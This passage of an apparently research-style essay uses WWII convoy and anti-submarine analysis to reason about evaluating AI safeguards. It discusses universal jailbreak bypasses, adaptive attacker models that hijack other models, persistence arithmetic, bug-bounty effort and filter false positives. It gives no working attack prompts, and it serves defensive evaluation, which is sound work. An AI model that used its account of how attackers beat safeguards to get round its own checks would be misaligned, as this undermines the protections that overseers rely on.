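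Counting escorts also ignores differences in how good they were. In November 1942 convoy SC107, with 42 ships and six warships, lost 15 ships to a pack of 14 U-boats. Most of its escorts had no working radar that could find a surfaced boat at night. The following spring, more than 40 U-boats gathered against ONS5, another convoy of 42 ships. They sank 13 merchant ships, but seven U-boats were lost. Many of the seven were sunk by escorts whose radar could find U-boats in thick fog without setting off the boats' search receivers. ONS5 also received reinforcements during the battle, so radar was not the only difference.

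The evidence on aircraft was stronger, because the analysts could compare days when the same convoys did and did not have air cover. They used only days from August to December 1942 when U-boats were known to be in contact. On 43 days without cover, U-boats torpedoed 75 ships, or 1.75 a day. On 38 days with cover, they torpedoed 23, or 0.6 a day. The daily rate with cover was about a third of the rate without it, although Weapons and Warfare describes the effect as a reduction of a third.

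Packs were slightly larger on days without air cover, averaging 5.5 boats against 4.9. Adjusting for pack size reduces the apparent benefit of air cover only a little, as convoy losses per U-boat in contact still fell by about 60 per cent. The adjustment may be too large, because aircraft could keep packs small by forcing U-boats to dive. The comparison remains imperfect because air cover required flyable weather and an airfield within range, and these conditions may themselves have affected the U-boats.

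Blackett used these figures in February 1943 to argue for more aircraft over the Atlantic. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, objected that with so many U-boats, the extra aircraft would prevent only a negligible proportion of their successes. Military History Now replies that Blackett had calculated the number of ships each aircraft saved. That number depended little on the size of the U-boat fleet, as long as each new aircraft covered a convoy that would otherwise have had no air cover.

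### Whether large convoys stayed safer

The Admiralty issued new orders in the spring of 1943, and convoys of up to a hundred ships were soon crossing the Atlantic. Losses in convoy fell sharply, and no convoy after ONS5 lost as many ships. But long-range aircraft, escort carriers and new radar arrived at about the same time, and the Germans withdrew most of their boats from the North Atlantic after May. The later record is therefore consistent with Blackett's advice but is hardly a test of it.

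After the war, Sternhell and Thorndike still recommended larger convoys. In one example, they calculated that a ship in a 90-ship convoy with nine escorts would face about a tenth of the risk of a ship in a 30-ship convoy with three. Much of the reduction came from aircraft, since fewer convoys meant more flying hours for each. But they counted escorts without allowing for the larger convoy's longer perimeter. Correcting for this with their own estimate of an escort's value makes the risk nearer a seventh.

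The argument also depended on how U-boats attacked. British naval staff had worried since September 1940 that U-boats might stay outside the escorts and fire salvoes at the convoy as a whole, which they called "browning". Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025) point out in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* that the geometry then favours the U-boats, because a convoy four times as large looks twice as dense from the side and each torpedo is twice as likely to hit a ship.

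In a computer simulation of the battle for convoy SC107, two groups of eight U-boats fired 64 torpedoes within about a minute and sank 29 ships, or 1.81 per boat. In the real battle, the U-boats sank 1.07 ships per boat present. The number of ships sunk per torpedo was about the same in both, so the gain came from getting every boat to fire. The simulation assumes that the escorts would not notice the boats in time, which was reasonable for SC107 but would have been much less reasonable once escorts had better radar.

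Lloyd and colleagues conclude that a ship in the larger convoy would be twice as vulnerable, which is right if the number of torpedoes fired is fixed. But the U-boats would have only a quarter as many convoys to find. If each sighting led to a salvo of the same size, the large convoy would lose twice as many ships as a small one but contain four times as many, so each ship would still be half as likely to sink. The Germans never adopted the tactic, so Blackett's advice was never tested against it.

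Convoys of any size also delivered cargo more slowly. American coastal ships in convoy carried only 69 per cent of what they could have carried by sailing alone, because they waited in port and travelled at the speed of the group. Using loss rates of 4 per cent per month at sea in convoy and 20 per cent alone, Sternhell and Thorndike calculated that ships sailing alone would have delivered more cargo in total for the first six or seven months, after which convoys would have overtaken them.

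### Setting a depth charge

Aircraft attacked U-boats with depth charges that exploded at a preset depth, usually 100 or 150 feet at the start of the war. This setting was an estimate of how deep a U-boat could dive before the aircraft arrived. The U-boat had typically been out of sight for 50 seconds by then, so at about 2 feet a second it would have reached 100 feet. It would also have moved sideways in an unknown direction, so crews spread their charges widely. Few of these attacks did any damage.

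E. J. Williams, the physicist who later succeeded Blackett at Coastal Command, saw that the average U-boat was too hard to hit to be worth aiming at. By the time a boat was 100 feet down, the aircraft's crew had little idea where it was. A boat on or just below the surface was easy to locate, but a charge set for 100 feet exploded too far below it. According to Lancaster University's account, a 250-pound charge was thought to destroy a U-boat within about 19 feet, so one set for 100 feet could sink only boats between about 81 and 119 feet down.

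About 40 per cent of sightings were of boats on the surface or recently submerged. Williams recommended setting the depth charges for these boats and dropping the charges closer together. The Admiralty was more interested in a bigger explosion. Its experts thought the force fell off in proportion to distance, but Coastal Command's analysts found that it fell more nearly with the square of the distance. Doubling the lethal radius would therefore take about four times the explosive force rather than twice, and changing the depth setting was far easier.

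Coastal Command reduced the setting to 50 feet by the end of 1941. Some charges still exploded at about 65 feet because of fuse errors, and the setting came down to 25 feet in the summer of 1942. Naval Gazing puts the early success rate at 1 per cent of attacks. The rate was 7 per cent in the second half of 1942. If all those successes were against boats near the surface, and 40 per cent of attacks were on such boats (the same as their share of sightings), about one in six of those attacks succeeded.

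American aircraft changed the setting of their depth charges from 75 feet to 25, and HistoryNet reports that their attacks became five times as deadly. The Germans thought their enemy had a new explosive, which was partly true. The historian Baxter gives much of the credit for the aircraft's success against U-boats to depth charges filled with Torpex, a more powerful explosive, and Coastal Command's tactical instructions specify Torpex charges set to 25 feet. We therefore cannot tell from the records how much of the rise from 1 to 7 per cent came from the depth setting. It is much more certain that the old setting was wrong for surfaced boats, because this follows from the 19-foot radius.

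The instructions also told crews that they should not normally drop depth charges on a boat that had been submerged for more than 30 seconds. Coastal Command allowed exceptions when the boat was threatening ships or the aircraft was about to go home. These attacks were meant to shake the U-boat badly or stop it from attacking, so counting them with the others would have made depth charges look less effective than they were.

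### Two rules for AI safeguards

Confounding can mislead an AI company in the same way. If a company applies a stricter filter to accounts it suspects, those accounts may get more harmful answers than the rest even if the filter works well, just as strongly escorted convoys may have faced harder attacks. It would be better to compare the same accounts with and without the filter, as long as the company doesn't decide when to switch it on based on what users are doing.

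An evaluator should also count distinct bypasses, not just harmful answers. A U-boat that sighted a convoy of 50 ships had found 50 targets at once, and an attacker who finds a general bypass is in a similar position. Suppose testers send 10,000 harmful requests to each of two models, and each model gives ten harmful answers. The attack success rate is 0.1 per cent for both. The first model made ten unrelated mistakes, none of which helps an attacker with any other request. The second model's ten harmful answers all came from one wording, which the testers tried on ten different topics and which worked every time. Anyone who learns that wording can use it for requests as different as fraud and weapons. The second model has a much worse problem, but the rate per request doesn't show the difference. A useful report would list each distinct bypass, the topics it works on and how long it keeps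 working.

The unit also affects how much evidence a test provides. If the testers made their 10,000 requests by applying 20 methods of attack to 500 questions, they have tried only 20 methods. By adding another 500 questions, they would learn more about which topics those methods work on, but almost nothing about a twenty-first method.

The depth-charge study suggests a second rule, which is to measure a safeguard on the attackers it can affect and report the others separately. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model and the company introduces an identity check. The check can obstruct the 300 who have ordinary accounts, but not the 700 who use stolen accounts that have already passed it or run a different model on their own computers. If the check stops 240 people, it has stopped 80 per cent of those it could reach and 24 per cent of the total. An engineer deciding whether to improve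 the check needs the first figure, because asking ordinary customers for more documents could stop at most another 60 people. An executive deciding whether the model is safe to offer needs to know about the other 700, who may include the most capable attackers.

The evaluator has to define the reachable group before seeing the results. Williams defined the group by how long a U-boat had been out of sight, which a crew could judge before attacking. If an evaluator counts only the people the safeguard stopped as reachable, the success rate will always be 100 per cent. The evaluator also has to check the group's size regularly, because attackers can leave it, as U-boats did in 1940 when they avoided Asdic by attacking on the surface. Similarly, an identity check reaches a smaller share of attackers when more of them buy stolen accounts.

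## Testing a safeguard before release against attackers who respond

Wartime radar sets performed worse on patrol than in trials. Two of the sets that British aircraft used over the Bay of Biscay had nominal ranges of up to 10 and up to 15 miles. McCue found that most of the available figures came from trials and called such results "notoriously optimistic". McCue's standard correction was to halve them, while C. H. Waddington, one of Coastal Command's analysts, recommended dividing by two and a half.

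The factor of two came from an estimate for human lookouts. In theory a lookout in an aircraft could see a surfaced U-boat 10 miles away, but Morse and Kimball thought that fatigue and other practical difficulties cut this to about 5. McCue checked the factor for radar against results from patrols off Morocco, where an American set had in effect searched 2,500 square miles an hour. At 150 knots, an aircraft searching at that rate covers a strip about 17 miles wide, or 8.3 miles on each side. The American set was 60 per cent better than the newer British one, which puts the British range at 5.2 miles. McCue did not apply the factor to figures that came from patrols, because they already reflected tired crews and bad weather.

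These discounts did not allow for an enemy who responded. A search receiver could pick up the older British radar at 10 to 15 miles, while the radar itself found U-boats at about 5. An alert crew therefore had time to dive, however well the set had done in trials. To find out how a safeguard copes with an opponent like that, an evaluator has to put one into the test. The procedure has five steps:

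1. Define the attacker, including their access, their budget of effort and the point at which the test stops.
2. Run a static test, and treat the result as the least that attackers can achieve.
3. Let testers see how the safeguard responds and change their approach.
4. Report success at several levels of effort, together with the false positives.
5. Fix what the testers found, then repeat steps 2 to 4.

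### Defining the attacker

Someone who has a copy of a model's weights can study its inner workings, while a customer of an online service sees only the text it returns. Testers also need to decide what the attacker knows about the safeguards, whether a banned attacker can open another account, and whether the safeguard can link one attempt to the next. This last choice can matter a good deal. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested AI models attacking other AI models. The attackers won 31 of 54 contests when the defending model started fresh at each attempt, and 17 of 54 when it could see the earlier attempts.

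Testers should use the version of the product that attackers would use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for one set of harmful requests in two settings. The model answered 94.67 per cent of them harmlessly through the plain programming interface, and 99.53 per cent in the consumer app, which adds written safety instructions. The failure rate was about 11 times as high without those instructions. Neither figure includes the effect of the separate filters that Anthropic runs on live traffic.

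The budget and the stopping rule should suit the attacker that the company is worried about. To imitate a small-time fraudster, the company might give each of ten testers 40 hours, an ordinary account and a new one after every ban. Each tester stops after finding a method that works on eight out of ten fraud requests, or when the 40 hours run out. The company should write these rules down before the test begins. Otherwise, testers who give up early will make the safeguard look strong, and an executive who dislikes the result can decide afterwards that a bypass was too narrow to count.

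### What a static test can show

A static test is a sensible first step because it needs few resources and gives every version of a safeguard the same requests. In 2026, OpenAI used its own set of attempted bypasses to compare how two models handled forbidden hacking requests. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor.

The success rate in a static test should be a lower bound on what attackers can achieve, because they can always start with requests that are already public. But it may be far below the rate they can reach, because developers train their models on well-known attacks, which then stop working. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tried three public sets of harmful requests and dropped two because models with no added safeguards already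 refused nearly everything in them. The success rates on those two sets were 0.7 and 2.2 per cent.

Attacks written for one model also tend to fail on others. Jain and colleagues took messages that had worked against one model and tried them on another, where they succeeded in 44 of 372 trials, or about 12 per cent. A static test of attacks written for older models will therefore usually make a new model look safer than it is.

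Evaluators also calculate success rates in different ways. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) distinguishes the average over all tries from the share of harmful goals that attackers reach at least once within a fixed number of tries. Suppose testers make ten tries at each of 100 goals and succeed in 50 of the 1,000 tries. The average success rate is 5 per cent, but if each success is on a different goal, the testers have reached half of their goals. The share of goals reached is normally the more useful figure, because an attacker may need only one success.

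### Letting the attacker try again

Bayoumi and colleagues measured how much a static test misses. They sent each of 300 harmful requests once to two small models with public weights, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Then another AI model played the attacker, with up to ten tries at each of the same 300 goals, and read the reply after every try. They repeated this with three safeguards. The first reminded the model to decline harmful requests, and the second marked the user's text as data rather than instructions. The third, a layered safeguard, did both and also had the model check its answer before releasing it.

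| Model | Safeguard | Static success rate | Success within ten tries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 2.2 |
| Qwen | Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 2.6 |
| Qwen | Marking | 20.3% | 56.7% | 2.8 |
| Qwen | Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.6 |
| Llama | None | 21.7% | 47.7% | 2.2 |
| Llama | Reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 2.0 |
| Llama | Marking | 7.0% | 31.3% | 4.5 |
| Llama | Layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 2.9 |

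An evaluator who applied the wartime discount by multiplying each static rate by 2.5 would have underestimated the adaptive attacker's success rate in five of the eight rows. No other single multiplier would do much better, because the ratio of adaptive to static rates ranges from 2.0 to 4.6. The static test could also lead a company to choose the wrong safeguard. On Llama, it showed no real difference between the reminder and the marking, but an attacker with ten tries beat the marking about twice as often as the reminder.

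Attacks on more capable models succeed much less often on the first try, and testing them with a single try is even less informative. Jain and colleagues presented a benchmark of 21 scenarios at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. In each scenario, an attacker tries to make a model doing a job, such as answering support tickets, break one of its rules. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in a total of 945 contests. Depending on the defender, attackers won between 0 and 1 per cent of contests in the first round, and between 7.9 and 16.8 per cent within 15 rounds. The rate was still rising when the contests ended. The conference abstract had given a slightly higher range of 8.3 to 19.0 per cent for the longer contests.

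In many of the scenarios, an outsider tries to hijack a model that is working for somebody else, so these rates do not measure how often a model's own users could misuse it. But they show that a safeguard that looks almost perfect on the first try can still fail one time in six by the fifteenth.

Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. When the defender had to keep a password secret, attackers beat Opus in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3. When it had to judge an academic paper by the rules, they beat Gemini in 26 of 60 and Opus in none. The attackers also differed in the weaknesses they found. Together, the three attacking models found about twice as many distinct winning messages as the best of them did alone, although they needed three times as many contests. A company that relies on one kind of tester will probably miss some bypasses that another kind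 would find.

### The arithmetic of persistence

Suppose each try at getting round a safeguard has a 1 per cent chance of success, and the result of one try does not affect the next. The chance that *n* tries all fail is 0.99 to the power *n*. This is about one half after 69 tries and about 5 per cent after 300, so an attacker who makes 300 tries has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. If the safeguard reduced the success rate to 0.1 per cent, the attacker would need about 3,000 tries for the same chance. That is a lot for a person typing but not for a computer program, unless the company limits how fast one customer can send requests.

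A real attacker's tries are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer than 300 tries. Once they find a working bypass, they can reuse it, so the second success may take only one more try. Dependence between tries can also hurt the attacker. If a safeguard always blocks the same 99 requests out of 100 and always misses the other one, its average failure rate is 1 per cent, but someone who repeats a blocked request 300 times will fail every time. The company may also ban the attacker long before the 300th try.

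When Qwen had no safeguard, the attacker's tries at the same request tended to fail together. The first try succeeded on roughly a third of the requests. If the tries had been independent, at least one of ten would have succeeded on more than 95 per cent of requests, but the actual figure was 74 per cent. Some requests were presumably much harder than others, so after a few tries mostly the hard ones were left.

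It is less clear how much attackers gain by reading the replies. Bayoumi and colleagues reran their attack on 100 of the requests, telling the attacker only that each try had failed. Against the layered safeguard on Qwen, the attacker succeeded on 41 requests, compared with 48 when it could read the replies, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Jain and colleagues found a much larger effect. All their attackers had 15 tries, but those with a record of their earlier tries and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those without one won none.

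The two results may be compatible. The attacker without a record could not tell what it had already tried, so it may have kept repeating itself, whereas the attacker in the other experiment lost only the replies. The models also differed. Qwen is small and its refusals were fairly easy to overcome, so an attacker had less to learn from them. Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that companies are unlikely to gain much by making refusals less informative. That seems right for a weak model, but a company with a better-defended model should run both versions of the test before assuming the same.

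### Hours of effort in recent tests

A finding of "no bypass found" means little unless we know how much effort the testers put into looking. The AI Security Institute suggests setting thresholds on measurements of this effort for a given level of risk, so that developers and others can see how a test result leads to a decision about release. Turning hours of effort into an estimate of harm prevented is a separate problem.

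The table below gives some recent results. SC Media reported those for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and Anthropic's system card gives those for Fable 5.1, released in September. A universal bypass is one that works on many different harmful requests. The government results come from the AI Security Institute's red team, whose testers play the attacker. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team's work on ChatGPT, and *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the team's testing, compares different kinds of request made to one model.

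| Testers | Target | Effort | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Fable 5 | About 100,000 attempts, an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal bypass; two that worked on specific tasks | SC Media |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No bypass | SC Media |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No universal bypass; no working attack from Fable 5.1 alone | Anthropic |
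| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing usable in an attack | Anthropic |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker | Fable 5.1 | 200 harmful or borderline questions | Useful information on two, both borderline | Anthropic |
| Government red team | Newest ChatGPT, May 2026 | About 6 hours | Hacking tips | The Star |
| Government red team | One unnamed model | About 5 hours | Bypass for biological misuse | *State of Jailbreaks* |
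| Government red team | The same unnamed model | About 10 minutes | Bypass for other kinds of harm | *State of Jailbreaks* |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the testers had different skills and goals. Getting some hacking tips is easier than finding a universal bypass. Hours of effort aren't directly comparable either. The public bounty averaged one attempt every 36 seconds, which suggests that many attempts were automated or quick variations on earlier ones. A thousand hours of such attempts may be worth less than a few hundred hours of planned work by experts.

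The AI Security Institute needed about 30 times as long to get past one model's safeguards for biological misuse as for other harms. *State of Jailbreaks* attributes the gap to companies' investment in protecting against a narrow set of requests. A company that reports only its best-defended category will therefore make its other safeguards look stronger than they are. The institute also found that, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to bypass as the other. The UK government reports that the time to find a universal bypass rose from minutes to several hours. The institute has still found a way past every system it has tested.

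The Trajectory Labs result shows why the company needs to define success in advance. The testers reported 11 possible bypasses. Anthropic's review found that one involved only work its rules allow and six ended without a working attack. The other four produced a working attack, but only with the help of a second, weaker AI model. The testers had no successes if Fable 5.1 must produce the attack by itself, but four if it's enough that someone using Fable 5.1 ends up with one. Real attackers can use as many models as they like. Anthropic expects that less capable models would produce similar results without Fable's help, and if so, those four bypasses matter much less. Testing the weaker model alone on the same tasks could check this.

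The argument about Fable 5's safeguards continued after the model was tested. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have found a bypass shortly after the release, and that Anthropic denied it was real. Another technique worried the US government enough to prompt export controls. Before the release, testers in the public bounty had spent about 1,000 hours on the model. If 10,000 people each spend one evening trying to get past a released model, they will exceed that total.

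### False positives and thresholds

A company could stop every bypass by refusing every request, so testers need to measure false positives at the same safeguard setting they use to measure bypasses. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) does this. Experts wrote 500 adversarial requests about weapons, political violence and crime, and paired each with a harmless request on a similar subject. For each adversarial request, they wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer would actually help someone do harm. A panel of AI models then used the questions to grade the answers. Each model under test received a risk score and an over-refusal score, both out of 100, where lower is better.

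| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

This test is static because its requests are fixed, and newer models have since replaced all four in the table. It is still useful to report both risk scores and refusals of harmless requests, as the table does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk score, but it also refused about a fifth of the harmless requests. A company might reasonably prefer o1, which scored about 8 points higher on risk but refused only a quarter as many harmless requests.

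As a company adds safeguards, each further gain in safety can also bring a larger increase in wrongful refusals. On Qwen, the reminder that Bayoumi and colleagues tested cut the adaptive attacker's success by 11.7 percentage points for each extra point of wrongful refusals. The layered safeguard cut success by only 2.9 points for each extra point. It raised wrongful refusals from 9.6 to 19.6 per cent on Qwen, and from 8.0 to 25.6 per cent on Llama. The harmless requests in that test were written to resemble harmful ones, so the rates would be much lower in ordinary use.

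Even a very low false positive rate can produce many false positives, because most conversations are legitimate. In an invented example, a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter flags 90 per cent of the harmful conversations (90) and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones (about 10,000). Fewer than 1 per cent of the flags are correct, so a reviewer would have to read about 112 flagged conversations, on average, to find a harmful one.

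A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests would not reveal this. With 500 of each, the same filter would flag 450 harmful requests and perhaps one harmless one, so nearly all its flags would be correct. The result differs only because the share of harmful requests is different. A company therefore needs a rough idea of what share of the requests it receives will be harmful before it can predict how many of its flags will be correct.

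A filter usually gives each conversation a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which it acts. In the invented case, suppose a higher threshold cuts the false positives to 0.01 per cent but catches only 70 of the 100 harmful conversations. The filter now flags about 1,070 conversations, 6.5 per cent of them correctly, and misses 20 more harmful ones than before. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the company does after a flag. If it bans everyone it flags, the lower threshold would wrongly ban about 10,000 people. If it only sends the request to a less capable model, those people lose much less, and the lower threshold may be the better choice.

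When a request triggers one of Anthropic's filters for Fable, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers it instead. Anthropic says it deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Attempted attacks are probably far rarer, so most of these sessions were probably harmless or borderline.

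The system card for Fable 5.1 reports that the model refused only 0.34 per cent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in the consumer app. But this figure excludes the filters, as do the figures for harmful requests. A security engineer whose work often triggers the filters could have a much higher share of harmless requests blocked. Anthropic reports that the filters block defensive security work less often in Fable 5.1 than in Fable 5, but still more often than in Claude Opus 5. The fairest comparison would give both the false positive rate and the adaptive attacker's success rate for the complete product, with every layer set to the threshold that customers will have.

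### Testing again after a fix

When testers find a bypass, the developer usually changes the safeguard and tries the bypass again. This is a static test, and its result can be misleading even for that bypass, because models do not always give the same answer to the same message. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks three times each against the same unchanged models, and only 67 per cent of the replays worked. A developer who changed the safeguard and replayed one such attack once would see the attack fail about a third of the time even if the change did nothing. Replaying the attack several times before and after the change gives a much better idea of whether the change worked.

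A fix may also work in some scenarios and not in others. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defending models to trust their original task over later text that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, attackers' wins fell from 110 in 270 contests to 70. In two of the scenarios, wins fell from 13 and 10 out of 45 to none, and a developer who had tested only those two would have thought the problem solved. In the password scenario, wins stayed at 18 out of 45.

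Retesting can also show that part of a safeguard is doing harm. In the first version of the layered safeguard, a filter applied the other protections only to requests it classified as risky, to avoid inconveniencing ordinary users. The filter classified 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe. Those 116 produced 73 per cent of the successful attacks, so Bayoumi and colleagues removed the filter and protected every request.

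The developer also needs a new round of adaptive testing, since attackers will look for a way round the fix. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked the model against bypasses from earlier rounds and then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that when Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026, a new filter blocked the technique behind the export controls in over 99 per cent of cases. That is good evidence about one technique, but it does not show how long an attacker would need to find a variation that works. Even for the original technique, a block rate of exactly 99 per cent would leave the 1 per cent chance per try in the example above, and an attacker with 300 independent tries would probably get through.

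### Whether any safeguard could pass

Evidence supports the view that a determined enough tester will get past any safeguard, so some developers may object that a test with unlimited effort would fail every safeguard and not help anyone choose between them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gave adaptive attackers large computing budgets, and they got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. A test like this can show that a claim of near-perfect protection is wrong. It is less useful to a company that already expects its safeguard to fail eventually and wants to know how much work an attacker will need to do.

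A safeguard can be worth having even if someone will eventually defeat it. McCue argues that wartime devices with known weaknesses could still be useful for a while, because the other side needed time to realise that a device was in use, argue about what it was and introduce a countermeasure. People attacking AI models may need less time, since they can see at once from a refusal that something has blocked them. But a safeguard that takes an expert 40 hours to bypass will still stop many people who would have got past one that took ten minutes, at least until someone publishes the bypass.

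A tester should record what a bypass does as well as how long it took to find. Anthropic's draft scale rates bypasses of its hacking safeguards from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. A bypass that gives attackers nothing new scores 0, however quickly the testers found it. In one of Anthropic's examples, someone tricks a model into finding a famous software flaw from 2021. The bypass would have been serious when nobody else knew about the flaw, but it scores 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

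Limiting testers' effort makes it possible for a safeguard to pass, but a company can set the limit so low that every safeguard passes. It should base the limit on the attackers it wants to stop and the tools they can get. Bayoumi and colleagues ran all eight of their adaptive tests in about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card, at around four minutes for each harmful goal, so even an amateur could be that persistent. Expert hours can also become a less useful measure when attacks are automated. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal bypasses in the best-defended systems. A company that had decided in January that 40 hours of expert work was enough to deter the people it worried about would then have had to check whether a program could do that work for them.

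## Counting detections when attackers hide

Once a safeguard is in use, a company can count the misuse it detects, for example the accounts it bans each month. This count is as ambiguous as a count of blocked requests. It can rise because the detectors improved, staff spent more time searching, more people misused the model, or attackers took less care.

Coastal Command's analysts had this problem with U-boat sightings in the Bay of Biscay. Aircraft sighted 26 U-boats there in June 1942 and 20 in July. July's total was still higher than in any of the first five months of the year, but the aircraft had flown 3,750 hours, up from 2,600 in June, so sightings per 1,000 hours had fallen from 10 to about 5. The number of U-boats in the Bay, which also affects how many are sighted, had changed too.

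### The operational sweep rate

The analysts allowed for both changes with the operational sweep rate, which Morse and Kimball build up in steps. They divide sightings by flying hours to allow for the amount of searching. A larger area takes more flying to search, so they multiply by the area. Finally, they divide by the average number of U-boats present. This gives:

operational sweep rate = sightings ÷ (flying hours × U-boats per square mile)

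The unit is square miles per hour, as if the aircraft searched that much sea perfectly and saw nothing anywhere else.

For June 1942, the Allies estimated that an average of three U-boats were in the Bay, which had 130,000 square miles of searchable water. Multiplying 2,600 hours by 3/130,000 gives 0.06, and dividing 26 sightings by 0.06 gives 433 square miles per hour. For July, they estimated four U-boats, and the same calculation gives 173 square miles per hour.

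After the war, analysts could replace the estimates with figures from the war diary of Karl Dönitz, the admiral who commanded the U-boats. McCue reports averages of 5.23 boats for June and 4.03 for July, which give sweep rates of 249 and 172. Searching had become less effective, as the Allied estimates suggested, but the sweep rate had fallen by 31 per cent rather than 60.

Morse and Kimball also compared sweep rates with a theoretical maximum. An aircraft flying at 150 knots and seeing every U-boat within 10 miles on either side would search 3,000 square miles an hour. Actual rates were often about a tenth of that. They thought U-boats being submerged accounted for a factor of about three, and poorly practised lookouts for part of the rest.

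In one region the sweep rate rose suddenly between April and May, almost entirely because the U-boats came closer to shore and stayed on the surface longer to find more ships. This exposed them to too many attacks, and in June they became cautious again. The sweep rate can therefore rise because attackers have become bolder, even if the searchers are no better than before.

Flying hours are also an imperfect measure of searching. McCue quotes Waddington, who insisted that the fundamental measure was "miles flown in the operational area". An aircraft flying at 200 knots covers twice as much sea as one at 100 knots in the same time. Some officers objected that U-boats surfaced at random, so a blimp waiting over one spot should do as well as a moving aircraft. Waddington replied that this would be true only if the aim were to see a U-boat break the surface. An aircraft that keeps moving can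 also find boats that surfaced earlier and are still on the surface.

Flying hours are good enough for comparing aircraft that fly at the same speed, but comparing a fast aircraft with a slow one requires miles flown. Coastal Command's formula therefore accounted for speed by using distance. According to the Air Ministry's history, the expected number of sightings was the distance flown, times the width of sea searched, times the number of surfaced U-boats per square mile.

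### How submergence distorted the estimates

Calculating the sweep rate requires knowing how many U-boats were there to be found. The table below gives McCue's data for five months, with the sweep rates calculated from each set of U-boat numbers.

| Month | Sightings | Flying hours | U-boats present (Allied estimate) | U-boats present (German records) | Sweep rate (Allied estimate) | Sweep rate (German records) |
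|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | 26 | 2,600 | 3 | 5.23 | 433 | 249 |
| July 1942 | 20 | 3,750 | 4 | 4.03 | 173 | 172 |
| May 1943 | 98 | 5,350 | 8 | 11.35 | 298 | 210 |
| June 1943 | 60 | 5,900 | 4 | 7.30 | 331 | 181 |
| July 1943 | 81 | 8,700 | 5 | 10.29 | 242 | 118 |

The Allied estimate for July 1943 makes searching look twice as effective as it was. The Allies estimated that U-boats made 78 crossings of the Bay that month, close to the 77 in German records, but they underestimated how long each crossing took. Their figures imply about 48 hours, while the German ones imply about 99. The U-boats were moving more slowly because they were spending more time submerged. As a result, there were on average twice as many U-boats in the Bay as the analysts thought.

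The error also grew as the U-boats hid more, which distorted the trend. Based on the Allied estimates, the sweep rate rose from May to June, and in July it was still about four-fifths of its May level. Based on the German records, it fell in both months, to little more than half its May level. July was still a good month for the Allies, who sank 13 U-boats in the Bay. They flew far more than in May and sank a larger share of the boats they sighted.

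*Offensive Search*, the thirteenth chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's report, has figures that show how this error arises. A U-boat that spent half its time on the surface took 42 hours to cross a 300-mile band of the Bay, 21 of them on the surface. A boat that spent only a tenth of its time there took 125 hours, 13 of them on the surface.

Suppose every U-boat changes from the first pattern to the second while the number of crossings and the amount of flying stay the same. Aircraft can find the boats only on the surface, so sightings fall by 38 per cent. Each crossing takes three times as long, so the number of boats in the Bay triples, and the true sweep rate falls by almost 80 per cent. An analyst who still assumes a 42-hour crossing will calculate that the sweep rate fell by only 38 per cent.

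If the analyst counted only surfaced U-boats in the density, as Coastal Command's formula did, the sweep rate would not fall, because the aircraft would be just as good as before at finding boats they could see. That version is better for judging a radar or a crew, while the version that counts every boat shows how well the U-boats are hiding. An evaluator who doesn't say which version they use could report that detection is as good as ever when most attackers have become invisible.

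According to the Air Ministry's history, estimates of U-boat density in the Bay were at times probably accurate to within about 20 per cent. The Admiralty based them on radio direction-finding, the U-boats' regular cycles of activity and other information. German tactics often stayed the same for months and then changed suddenly, so the estimates were likely to be worst just after a change, when the analysts most needed them.

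Morse and Kimball considered an estimate within a factor of three good enough to calculate a sweep rate. All the Allied estimates in the table meet that standard, including the one for July 1943. They were good enough to show that aircraft were finding only a small fraction of what they could in theory. But the errors in May and June 1943, though smaller than July's, made a fall look like a rise.

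### Patrols near base and far out

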